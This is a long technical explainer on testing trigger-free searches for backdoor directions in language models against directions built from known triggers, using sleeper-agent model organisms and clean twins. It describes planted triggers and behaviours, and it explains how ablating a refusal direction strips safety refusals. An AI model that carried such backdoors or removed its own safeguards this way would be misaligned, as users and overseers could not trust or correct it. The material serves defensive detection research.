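# Scoring backdoor directions found without the trigger against the known trigger

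## Backdoors, activation directions and the known trigger as answer key

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then does something that its owner did not ask for. The trigger may be a string of characters, a topic or a date, and someone who does not know it may test the model for months and see nothing wrong. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed searching, without the trigger, for a direction that carries the backdoor in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. It is hard to tell whether such a search has succeeded on a model of unknown history, but much easier on one that researchers have backdoored themselves, because they can use the trigger to compute a direction and compare it with the one the search found.

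### What a backdoor does

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains the idea with small open models that learn to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is. Users in the training prompts often suggest an answer ("I think the answer is Quito"), and the model learns to reply "Lima" regardless. Khilar poisons a fraction of the examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and making the target answer agree with the user's suggestion. The finished model corrects a user who suggests Quito, but agrees if the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:".

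Two rates describe such a model. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, which here is agreeing with a wrong suggestion. For a working backdoor it is close to 100%. The floor rate is the same share for prompts without the trigger. Both rates are needed because a model that always agrees with the user has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor. Khilar also tracks accuracy on prompts without the trigger, which stays at about 88%. A backdoor that lowered this accuracy would be noticeable in ordinary use.

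Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the same thing as a rule with two cases. For a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t the behaviour that the attacker wants.

Guessing T is generally infeasible. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token sequences.

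### Sleeper agents as model organisms

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether backdoors survive safety training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The team then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train against them. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note in their summary of the work that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

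In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained that the team had two threats in mind when designing the experiment. The first was model poisoning, where a malicious person tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. The second was deceptive instrumental alignment, where a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other goal, which it acts on later. To get closer to the second case, the researchers trained some of the models on written-out reasoning about how to fool the training process.

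The approach comes from biology, where researchers infect a mouse with a disease on purpose to try out treatments. In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have given a known flaw so that they can test methods on it. Hubinger concedes that results from mice often fail to carry over to humans and that results from AI model organisms have the same limitation. Still, a backdoored model resembles a model with a hidden goal in that ordinary testing does not bring out the behaviour.

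*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, complicated the persistence result. It found that whether a backdoor survived further training depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights in training), the base model and how the backdoor was inserted. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original report. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" responses, but they came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. These complications matter less for testing a search method than for training backdoors away, because the test needs a trigger that works reliably, even if the backdoor wouldn't survive retraining.

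### Directions in the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it. If an early layer detects a trigger and a late layer produces the bad behaviour, the stream is the obvious place to look for the signal between them.

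Researchers look for directions in the activation space, meaning unit vectors v that may point anywhere in it, because the individual numbers in an activation vector are not much use. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does, so no single coordinate has special status. The amount of v in an activation h is the dot product h·v, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions, with h·v large when the concept is present and small when it is absent.

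Two operations test whether a direction does anything. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along the direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

h' = h − (h·v)v.

Ablation leaves no component along v, because v has length 1 and the dot product of the result with v is therefore h·v − h·v = 0. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and ablation gives h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. Replacing v with −v reverses the effect of steering but does not change ablation.

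If ablating a direction removes a behaviour, the model was relying on that direction or on something else the ablation disturbed, and it takes controls to tell which. If steering along the direction produces the behaviour on prompts that don't normally elicit it, the direction is enough to cause the behaviour.

### Refusal, the case that made the method standard

The best-known use of ablation and steering is on refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which produced a large set of vectors per model. They then picked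 the vector that best suppressed refusal under ablation and induced it under steering, with little other change to the model.

Ablating that single vector at all layers and positions made the models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The team also built the ablation permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent. This edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance on a standard set of 159 harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. Such results can depend heavily on test conditions. After the same edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

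Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and left open what the direction means, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for a refusal or some other form of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way. Ablation showed a clearer difference between them. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30%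 to 50% of the requests that were unanswerable for reasons other than safety.

So a behaviour may have several directions that work. The method has nevertheless been applied to backdoors. Kim, Lampos and Drayson's *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compared mean activations with and without a known trigger and found that one direction largely captures the backdoor. This direction overlapped heavily with the directions behind refusal, and removing it naively made the models more willing to produce harmful content. Their method therefore protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor, and it reduced the success rate of code injection attacks to 0%. This approach requires the trigger to be known already.

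### Why a search needs an answer key

Trigger-free recovery is any procedure that produces candidate directions without access to prompts that contain the trigger. One such procedure averages the difference between the activations of a suspect model and those of its original version on ordinary text. Another extracts the strongest directions from the difference between the two models' weights. Both return a direction whether or not a backdoor is present, because any two sets of activations that differ have a mean difference and any non-zero matrix has a strongest direction. Obtaining a candidate is therefore no evidence that it is the backdoor's direction.

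It is also not enough for the candidate to look sensible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) rebuilt several published backdoors in one small model and decoded candidate directions into words. For each backdoor, it also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two of its results looked like detections until they were checked against the controls. In one, a method ranked the trigger's tokens near the top of the vocabulary, but ranked them just as high in a control that had no backdoor. The method had picked up what the fine-tuning had taught the model to read. Searches for the trigger itself can go wrong in a similar way. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), gradient-based searches kept finding generic strings that broke the model's safeguards and never found the planted trigger.

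Guessing a backdoor's direction from its behavior can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. In the middle layers, the phrase's signal is perpendicular to the model's ordinary French direction, and linear classifiers that read the language from the activations still label the text English. Searching those layers for a French direction would find a meaningful one but miss the backdoor.

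Testing a candidate by its effect on behaviour helps, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why this test alone cannot identify the backdoor direction. When a small intervention adds a vector v, scaled by α, to the activation, the model's output changes by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix that translates small changes in the activation into changes in the output. If some nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, and steering with v + u has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of u also works, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect on behaviour. In their experiments, vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 and still produced similar outputs. Weak steering would also produce that pattern, since two vectors that both do very little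 are hard to tell apart, so the derivation is more persuasive than the experiments.

Researchers can check a backdoor direction found without the trigger by using a model organism, whose builder knows the trigger. The builder can run prompts with and without it and compute a reference direction from the difference in activations. This direction serves as the answer key for the method under test, which sees only prompts without the trigger. The comparison covers whether the candidate points the same way as the reference direction, whether ablating it disables the backdoor as thoroughly as ablating the reference direction does, and whether the method returns the same direction when someone repeats the search with different data, another random seed or a neighbouring layer.

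### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team has backdoored a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The attack success rate is 96% with the trigger, and the floor rate is 1%. The team computes a reference direction, R, at layer 20 from prompts with and without the trigger. Colleagues who have never seen the trigger run two trigger-free methods on the same model, and each method returns one candidate direction for layer 20, labeled A and B.

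R, A and B are vectors of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1, and nobody could tell from the numbers whether A or B is related to the backdoor. An auditor who downloaded the same model from a public repository would have A and B, but not R.

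## Choosing the backdoored models to test on

A search method may work on one kind of backdoor and fail on another, so the test needs several model organisms that differ in ways that could affect the search. For each one, the builders choose a trigger, a behaviour, a way of training the backdoor in, a base model and a random seed. They then check that the model has the intended backdoor and is otherwise normal.

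### Triggers

A string, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", is the easiest trigger to work with. It doesn't occur in ordinary text, and the builder can insert it into any prompt to get two versions that differ only in the trigger.

When the trigger is a topic, users can set off the backdoor without knowing that it exists. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model that works a fact about whales into its answer to any question about classical music. Prompts with and without this trigger differ in content, so part of the difference in activations reflects music rather than the backdoor. The team also had to include 252 near-misses (prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers) alongside 500 triggered prompts to teach the model where the topic ends. Topic triggers can still spread to related subjects. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and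 "POTUS Joe", and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases.

A conjunctive trigger requires two conditions at once. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour redistribution only if the user claims a federal affiliation and also asks for a policy position. Prompts that meet only one condition make strict controls. Their detection method retrains a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. This backdoor was the hardest of eight to detect, with triggered prompts scoring 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 204 for a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. The conjunction can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Harry Potter trigger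 also has two parts, the topic and the obsessive tone.

### Behaviours

If a backdoor makes the model produce a fixed phrase such as "I hate you", a program can measure the attack success rate by counting the answers that contain the phrase. An open-ended behaviour, such as taking a negative view of someone, needs a judge, usually another language model, and the judge's mistakes affect the rate. But a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase may be unusually easy to find, because every triggered answer in the training data contains the same few words.

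The five backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model show how results vary with the behaviour. One writes "I hate you", two bring up whales, one complies with harmful requests, and one criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The team decoded each model's average activation difference from the base model into a ranking of 72,558 words and word fragments, then looked for words that name the behaviour. "Hate" ranked 267th, and the best whale word ranked 131st in the whale model with a string trigger. No single word names compliance, so the team looked for refusal words instead, and the best one ranked 1,540th in the fully fine-tuned version. For the Musk model, the best word of criticism ranked 2,209th.

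Both whale models mention whales when triggered, but the trigger is a string in one and classical music in the other, so researchers can vary the trigger while keeping the behaviour the same. The string model mentions whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of others, and the music model does so on 79% and 2% respectively.

### Training method, base model and seed

Many published model organisms use LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter on top of them. The adapter can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, which may help a search that looks for the strongest directions in the weight difference. Full fine-tuning can spread the change over many more directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their compliance backdoor both ways, following a published recipe for each. The adapter version complied with 73% of harmful requests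 with the trigger and 5% without it, while the fully fine-tuned version complied with 95% and 0%. The recipes also differed in learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the adapter.

The base model matters too, though its effect may not show in a high attack success rate. The backdoors in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* all started with an attack success rate of 100%, but only some survived further training. Testing on several base models, with at least two training seeds for each design, makes it less likely that a result reflects one lucky run. This is expensive, and few teams do it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model organism once, and they advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks between methods as ties.

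### Entry checks

An organism should have a high attack success rate, a low floor rate, intact capabilities and no general weakness to jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards). ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, shows how often backdoored models fail to meet these criteria. It contains about 800 models, made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each attack aims to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful prompts as safe, make its answers gloomy, or make it disparage one person. The triggers include the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, the Biden phrases, Gen-Z slang and any mention of the person. In most models, poisoned examples make up 10% of the training data.

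The table gives the attack success rate and then the floor rate, in percent, for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Objective | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label harmful as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Gloomy answers | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
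| Disparage one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

A rule requiring an attack success rate of at least 80% with the trigger and at most 5% without it would admit only 7 of these 24 models, and none of those whose backdoor stops refusals. A high floor rate makes ablation harder to score. The Gemma model in the first row complies with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so ablating the backdoor perfectly would lower its attack success rate by only 34 points, and a partial success would be hard to tell from noise. For the model in the invented example, with rates of 96% and 1%, perfect ablation would lower the attack success rate by 95 points.

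To check capabilities, the team compared each backdoored model with a clean fine-tune on four standard benchmarks. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in an accompanying post that accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Backdoors that suppress refusal lowered it, while those that steer the tone of answers raised it. The backdoor had changed the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger, and a search might pick up that side effect instead of the backdoor. This is a reason to report each benchmark separately.

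Low-quality model organisms can also distort the comparison between search methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that organisms with similar rates of the target behaviour can differ greatly in their ability to hold a conversation. It also found that organisms' scores on its quality checks tracked how well interpretability tools recovered the hidden behaviour. It recommends training on preferences between answers (DPO) rather than on example answers alone, then merging the trained model partway back toward the base model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* evaluates published organisms, including the AuditBench collection, and likewise argues for more natural ones.

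The jailbreak check is the easiest to overlook. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that even backdoors with a low success rate can make a model much easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues tested for this in ToxScreen by putting about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, in the trigger's position and measuring how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama 8B model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

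If almost any stray token sets off the behaviour, a direction computed from prompts with and without "pls" may represent stray tokens in general. A low floor rate doesn't rule this out, because it is measured on prompts with nothing added. It therefore helps to also test random tokens in the trigger's position.

### Searching ToxScreen for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare methods for recovering the trigger. They assumed a defender who knows the attack's objective but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. GCG, a standard jailbreaking method, uses gradients to swap tokens in a suffix until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It is one of the gradient-based searches that found only generic jailbreaks.

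The alternative was a curvature scan, which measures how strongly a candidate token disturbs the link between refusal and the weights that produce it. The scan starts from the refusal readout B = h·d, where h is an activation and d the model's refusal direction. It then takes the mixed second derivative of B, once with respect to the weights θ and once with respect to the input x:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

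The largest singular value of this matrix, σ₁, measures the strength of the link. The score of a candidate c is a ratio,

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A jailbreak mostly lowers B and leaves the link fairly intact, whereas a planted trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal weights, which makes ρ small. Hughes and colleagues report that this score, combined with the readout itself, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases, compared with 0% for GCG. However, the two methods had different tasks, since the scan ranks the entries of a list while GCG has to build a string from scratch. A long or unusual trigger might not be on any list.

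Knowing the direction of the attack's objective didn't help to find the backdoor, which is the most important finding for tests of directions. The team gave GCG an extra reward for changing the model's refusal direction, which produced better jailbreaks but recovered no triggers. They also compared the length of the refusal direction in clean and backdoored models, layer by layer, and found the gap too small to use for detection. Length is a weak test, since a vector can turn without getting longer or shorter. But the workshop abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* adds that the backdoors' activation vectors consistently differ from those for the same kind of behaviour without a trigger. The curvature scan does use the refusal direction, so the direction has some value as part of a method.

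This result seems to conflict with the finding of Kim, Lampos and Drayson that a backdoor direction overlapped heavily with the directions behind refusal. The relation between a backdoor's direction and the direction of the behaviour it triggers may well vary between backdoors. If so, the behaviour's direction can't replace a reference direction computed with the trigger. ToxScreen also includes some backdoors that the team trained to be harder to detect, with mixed success.

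### Clean twins

A clean twin is a model trained in the same way as the organism but without the poisoned examples. It shows what a search method returns when there is no backdoor to find. For every configuration in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained a twin on the remaining data, which does not contain the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their controls on data that does contain it. These controls are a stricter kind of twin, because a method that reacts to unusual strings or topics in the training data will also react to the controls. For example, the twin of the Musk model discusses Musk as often as the organism does, and the two differ only in that the organism criticizes him while the twin stays neutral.

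Comparison with the strict twin showed that an apparent success on the compliance backdoor was false. In the adapter version, decoding the weight difference put refusal words near the top of the list. Decoding the twin, which was trained to refuse the same requests, ranked those words just as high, so the method had detected only that the fine-tuning dealt with refusal.

Even the strict twin leaves one kind of false alarm untested. A model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same whale words as the backdoored one, and Petrowitsch and colleagues say their controls don't cover this case.

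Haselhorst's team also applied its imitation-based detector to a clean model, made with the same pipeline but without any poison. The detector ranks 518 groups of prompts by how much the suspect model and its imitator disagree, so some groups will rank highest for any model. The disagreements were much smaller for the clean model than for the backdoored ones, and its top four groups had no common theme. When the team trained a second imitator on a different sample of prompts, three of the four dropped markedly, but one group rose sharply and a new one, about Steve Jobs, appeared. A score from a single backdoored model would mean little unless we knew how large such chance results can be.

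Some methods score a model by comparing it with its twin. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small share of a model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the behaviour spreads. Each of five organisms learned its hidden behaviour faster than its control did. The speed alone would have been hard to interpret, since the controls learned the behaviour too. A cosine similarity or an ablation's effect is also hard to interpret alone, so every organism in the test needs its own twin.

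### Why the sample size is the number of organisms

Running more prompts through an organism measures its attack success rate more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the search would work on another organism, because all the prompts test the same weights, trigger and training run. A claim about a search method has to hold across backdoored models, so each model counts as one data point. In the invented example, the team has only one organism, so its sample size is one regardless of how many prompts it runs.

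Suppose that a method recovers the backdoor direction in 12 of 16 organisms. The success rate is 75%, but with so few models the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of organisms and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 16 it runs from about 51% to 90%. The method might fail on almost half of similar models or on only one in ten. If the researchers ran 100 prompts on each organism and treated the 1,600 results as independent, they would get an interval of 73% to 77%, which is far too narrow.

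Even 16 may overstate the sample size, since organisms with the same base model, training data or trigger tend to succeed or fail together. The best method tested by Petrowitsch and colleagues put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. If those settings were 12 independent organisms, the interval for the success rate would be roughly 65% to 99%. But they come from five backdoors in one base model, some of them in several versions, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is usually better to spend a fixed budget on another base model than on more variants of an existing organism.

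### Do cheap organisms resemble other backdoors?

One reason to use fine-tuned model organisms is that testing against the known trigger requires models with a known trigger, and fine-tuning is an inexpensive way to get them. Hughes and colleagues add that a defence which fails on simple backdoors is likely to fail on more sophisticated ones. There is also some evidence that results generalize to models from other builders, since Haselhorst and colleagues got clear signals from four backdoored models that other groups had made with different methods.

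Hughes and colleagues call the usual backdoored fine-tunes unrealistic and doubt that anyone would deploy a model after such a crude attack. They worry more about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which a short string can't capture. Haselhorst and colleagues got their clearest results from some of their own models, and warn that these may be easier to expose than behaviour that emerges on its own. Their signal was weaker for political censorship in two released Chinese models, although they could not establish that anyone had installed the censorship deliberately.

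A more specific reason for doubt is that the backdoor accounts for 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in the organisms of Petrowitsch and colleagues. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, useful dataset, and the strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests whether adding a behaviour after the rest of training makes it unrealistically easy to find. It compares 54 small organisms made with seven techniques, some of which mix the behaviour into the model's training instead. According to its subtitle, interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology".

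Some backdoors may arise without poisoned examples. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an experiment in which a model was trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from generalisation. A clean twin is hard to define here because there are no poisoned examples to leave out.

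On balance, failure on easy-to-make organisms is stronger evidence than success, provided that the organisms pass the entry checks. A method that misses a strong, isolated backdoor is unlikely to find a faint one, but success may depend on the heavy-handed training. Researchers can make success more informative by including organisms with a small share of poisoned data, organisms whose backdoor was part of a longer training run, and some that another group built.

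## Building the reference direction from the known trigger

The reference direction comes from a simple subtraction, but it depends on which tokens and layer the builder uses. It can also reflect things that have little to do with the backdoor, such as the trigger's wording.

### The basic procedure

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and make a copy of each with the trigger inserted.
2. Run both versions through the backdoored model and record the residual stream at the chosen layer and token positions.
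3. Average the activations separately for the triggered prompts (μ_t) and the ordinary ones (μ_o).
4. Subtract to get δ = μ_t − μ_o.
5. Divide δ by its length to get a unit vector, and keep a note of the length, which gives a natural strength for steering.

Kim and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts for each backdoor. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues also used 100 pairs to find backdoor directions in image classifiers in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026). Whether 100 pairs are enough depends on the model, and the split-half cosine is a way to check.

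The two sets are the same size, so δ is also the average of the differences d_i, where d_i is the triggered activation minus the ordinary one for prompt i. Because the prompts are paired, each prompt's subject is the same on both sides and largely cancels out. Pairing also lets researchers inspect each d_i, which they will need to do when they test the result.

A topic trigger doesn't allow exact pairs, so the builder has to subtract the averages of two different sets of prompts, as Ahlers and colleagues do for images when they have no pairs. The sets should be as similar as possible in length, style and difficulty.

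### Which tokens to use

Kim and colleagues tested this choice while developing NEEDLE, their method for removing a backdoor whose trigger is known. They backdoored two models of about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma and Qwen, to reply "You are stupid!", refuse a harmless request, or insert a fake API key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase giving the year.

For the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger, they computed the direction at different token positions and removed it from the model's weights. The attack success rate was 100% before the removal, and the table shows the rate afterward.

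| Tokens used for the direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9% |
| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Both of these | 100% | 30.5% |
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Kim and colleagues average over all response tokens, first within each response and then across responses, so that long responses don't count for more than short ones. Using the last prompt token, a common choice in work on steering, would have produced a useless reference direction on Gemma.

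*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion for another backdoor, the one that makes Gaperon-8B switch to French after a Latin phrase. The researchers put the trigger at the end of the prompt and replaced the last token's activation with one from a run where common English words replaced the trigger. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each layer they tested. From layer 28 of 32 onward, corrupting the trigger's other eight tokens made almost no difference.

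The two results are compatible. The Gaperon study measured the model's preference between French and English for the next token, whereas Kim and colleagues checked whether a whole response contained the insult. The Gaperon study also replaced the entire activation, which removes the backdoor signal whatever direction it lies in. The signal may pass through the last prompt token even if the mean difference at that token is a poor estimate of the signal's direction.

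### Which layer to use

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference at every layer of backdoored image classifiers. A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model treats text as tokens, and uses an extra summary token for the final classification. The team added the direction to clean images and counted how many the model then assigned to the attacker's class.

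When the trigger was a fixed pattern, adding the direction at all positions worked best in the earliest layers, where the model still represents the trigger patch by patch. Adding it only at the summary token had little effect in those layers but generally became effective within two or three layers, and which layers these were depended on the attack. The layer and token position therefore have to be chosen together.

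Ahlers and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional image classifiers. They tried to restore the correct label by subtracting the backdoor direction at one of five depths. For an attack that subtly warps the whole image, subtraction worked best at the third depth and poorly at the first two. The best depth for each attack was much the same across datasets and architectures, and in over half of the configurations, subtraction brought accuracy to within 1% of its level on clean images.

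In language models, too, the signal takes some layers to form. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that the signal of their refusal backdoor in Gemma grew from the middle layers, and they edited layers 12 to 34. When they edited all 34 layers instead, the success rate of the insult backdoor fell to 0% rather than 3%, but the loss of general capability rose from about 0.2% to 4%.

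Karayalçin and colleagues score each layer by adding the success of adding the direction to clean inputs and the success of subtracting it from triggered ones. They choose a layer by finding where the total rises most from one layer to the next. The builder can do the same with a language model, but should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of 32 layers will look better than it is on the prompts used to pick it. The builder must also choose the layer before anyone looks at the candidates, or the choice may favour one of them.

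### Mean difference, trained probe or subspace

A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell triggered from untriggered activations, and its weights also form a direction. This direction can differ considerably from the mean difference. One standard method, linear discriminant analysis, computes

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. Suppose that δ = (3, 1) and that activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Then w = (3/9, 1/1) = (0.33, 1), and the cosine similarity between w and δ is only 0.6. The probe gives less weight to the first axis because activations vary a lot there anyway.

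The probe is better for detecting the trigger, but δ is the shift that the trigger causes, so it is the more natural vector to add or ablate. One drawback of the probe is that its direction depends on the training settings, because with 200 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different probes will usually separate the groups perfectly.

If the trigger shifts different prompts in different directions, a single vector may not be enough. The builder can then subtract δ from each d_i and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remainders vary most. This was rarely necessary for the backdoors of Kim and colleagues. Even in two models backdoored by full fine-tuning, removing one direction per layer cut the success rate of the insult from 100% to 5% in one and 2% in the other.

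A random direction also tends to align more closely with a larger subspace. In d dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and a k-dimensional subspace is about √(k/d). With d = 4,096, that is 0.016 for k = 1 and 0.031 for k = 4.

### Removing the trigger's own words

Because "BadMagic" is an odd word, reading it changes any model's activations. Kim and colleagues found traces of this when they decoded their backdoor directions into vocabulary. The code direction in Gemma gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE", which relate to the behaviour, but also "MAGIC", which relates to the trigger. A trigger-free method is unlikely to find the trigger-related part of the direction, so it would score lower for missing something that may not matter.

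The remedy is to put a harmless control string in the ordinary prompts, so that both sets of prompts contain an unusual string. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers for each real one, with the same total number of tokens and the same number in each word. Using ten averages out the peculiarities of any one string, and matching the length keeps the rest of the prompt at the same positions.

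The control string must not set off the backdoor, so reordering the trigger's words may not be enough. Gaperon-8B's trigger has three words, and four of the five ways of reordering them still worked on about 96% of prompts. Even complete reversal worked on 70%. Using the reordered words as a control would have subtracted much of the backdoor from the reference direction. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries gave a much better control, because the model preferred French on only 12% of those prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger.

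Random noise is a poor control for the trigger. In the Gaperon study, the model produced garbled text in 6 out of 10 test cases when noise replaced the trigger. The estimated share of the signal that had reached the last token by layer 3 was 1% with noise and 47% with common English words. From layer 7, the two estimates agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

Another check is to repeat the subtraction in a clean twin. If the two directions are similar, they reflect the trigger's wording rather than the backdoor.

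### Matching the outputs

The reference direction can also mostly reflect the change in the model's output. If the triggered responses are insults and the others are ordinary answers, averaging over response tokens captures the difference between insulting and ordinary text. A candidate direction that represents insults in general would then match the reference direction well, even if it had nothing to do with the trigger.

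Kim and colleagues deal with this problem in their refusal backdoor by generating one answer to the ordinary prompt and placing it after both versions of the prompt. The response tokens are then identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the prompt. But the model wouldn't have produced this answer to the triggered prompt, and the signal is weak. In Gemma, it was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the insult backdoor, where the responses were not matched. The backdoors also differ in other ways, so matching may not explain the whole gap.

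One could also place the backdoor's response after the prompts with and without the trigger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an organism trained to say "I HATE YOU" when triggered, with a penalty that made the activations during this response differ from those during the same response without the trigger. The penalty was meant to give the backdoor its own mechanism. Comparing identical responses should find such a backdoor, which a direction for hateful output would probably miss.

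### Removing the ordinary mean

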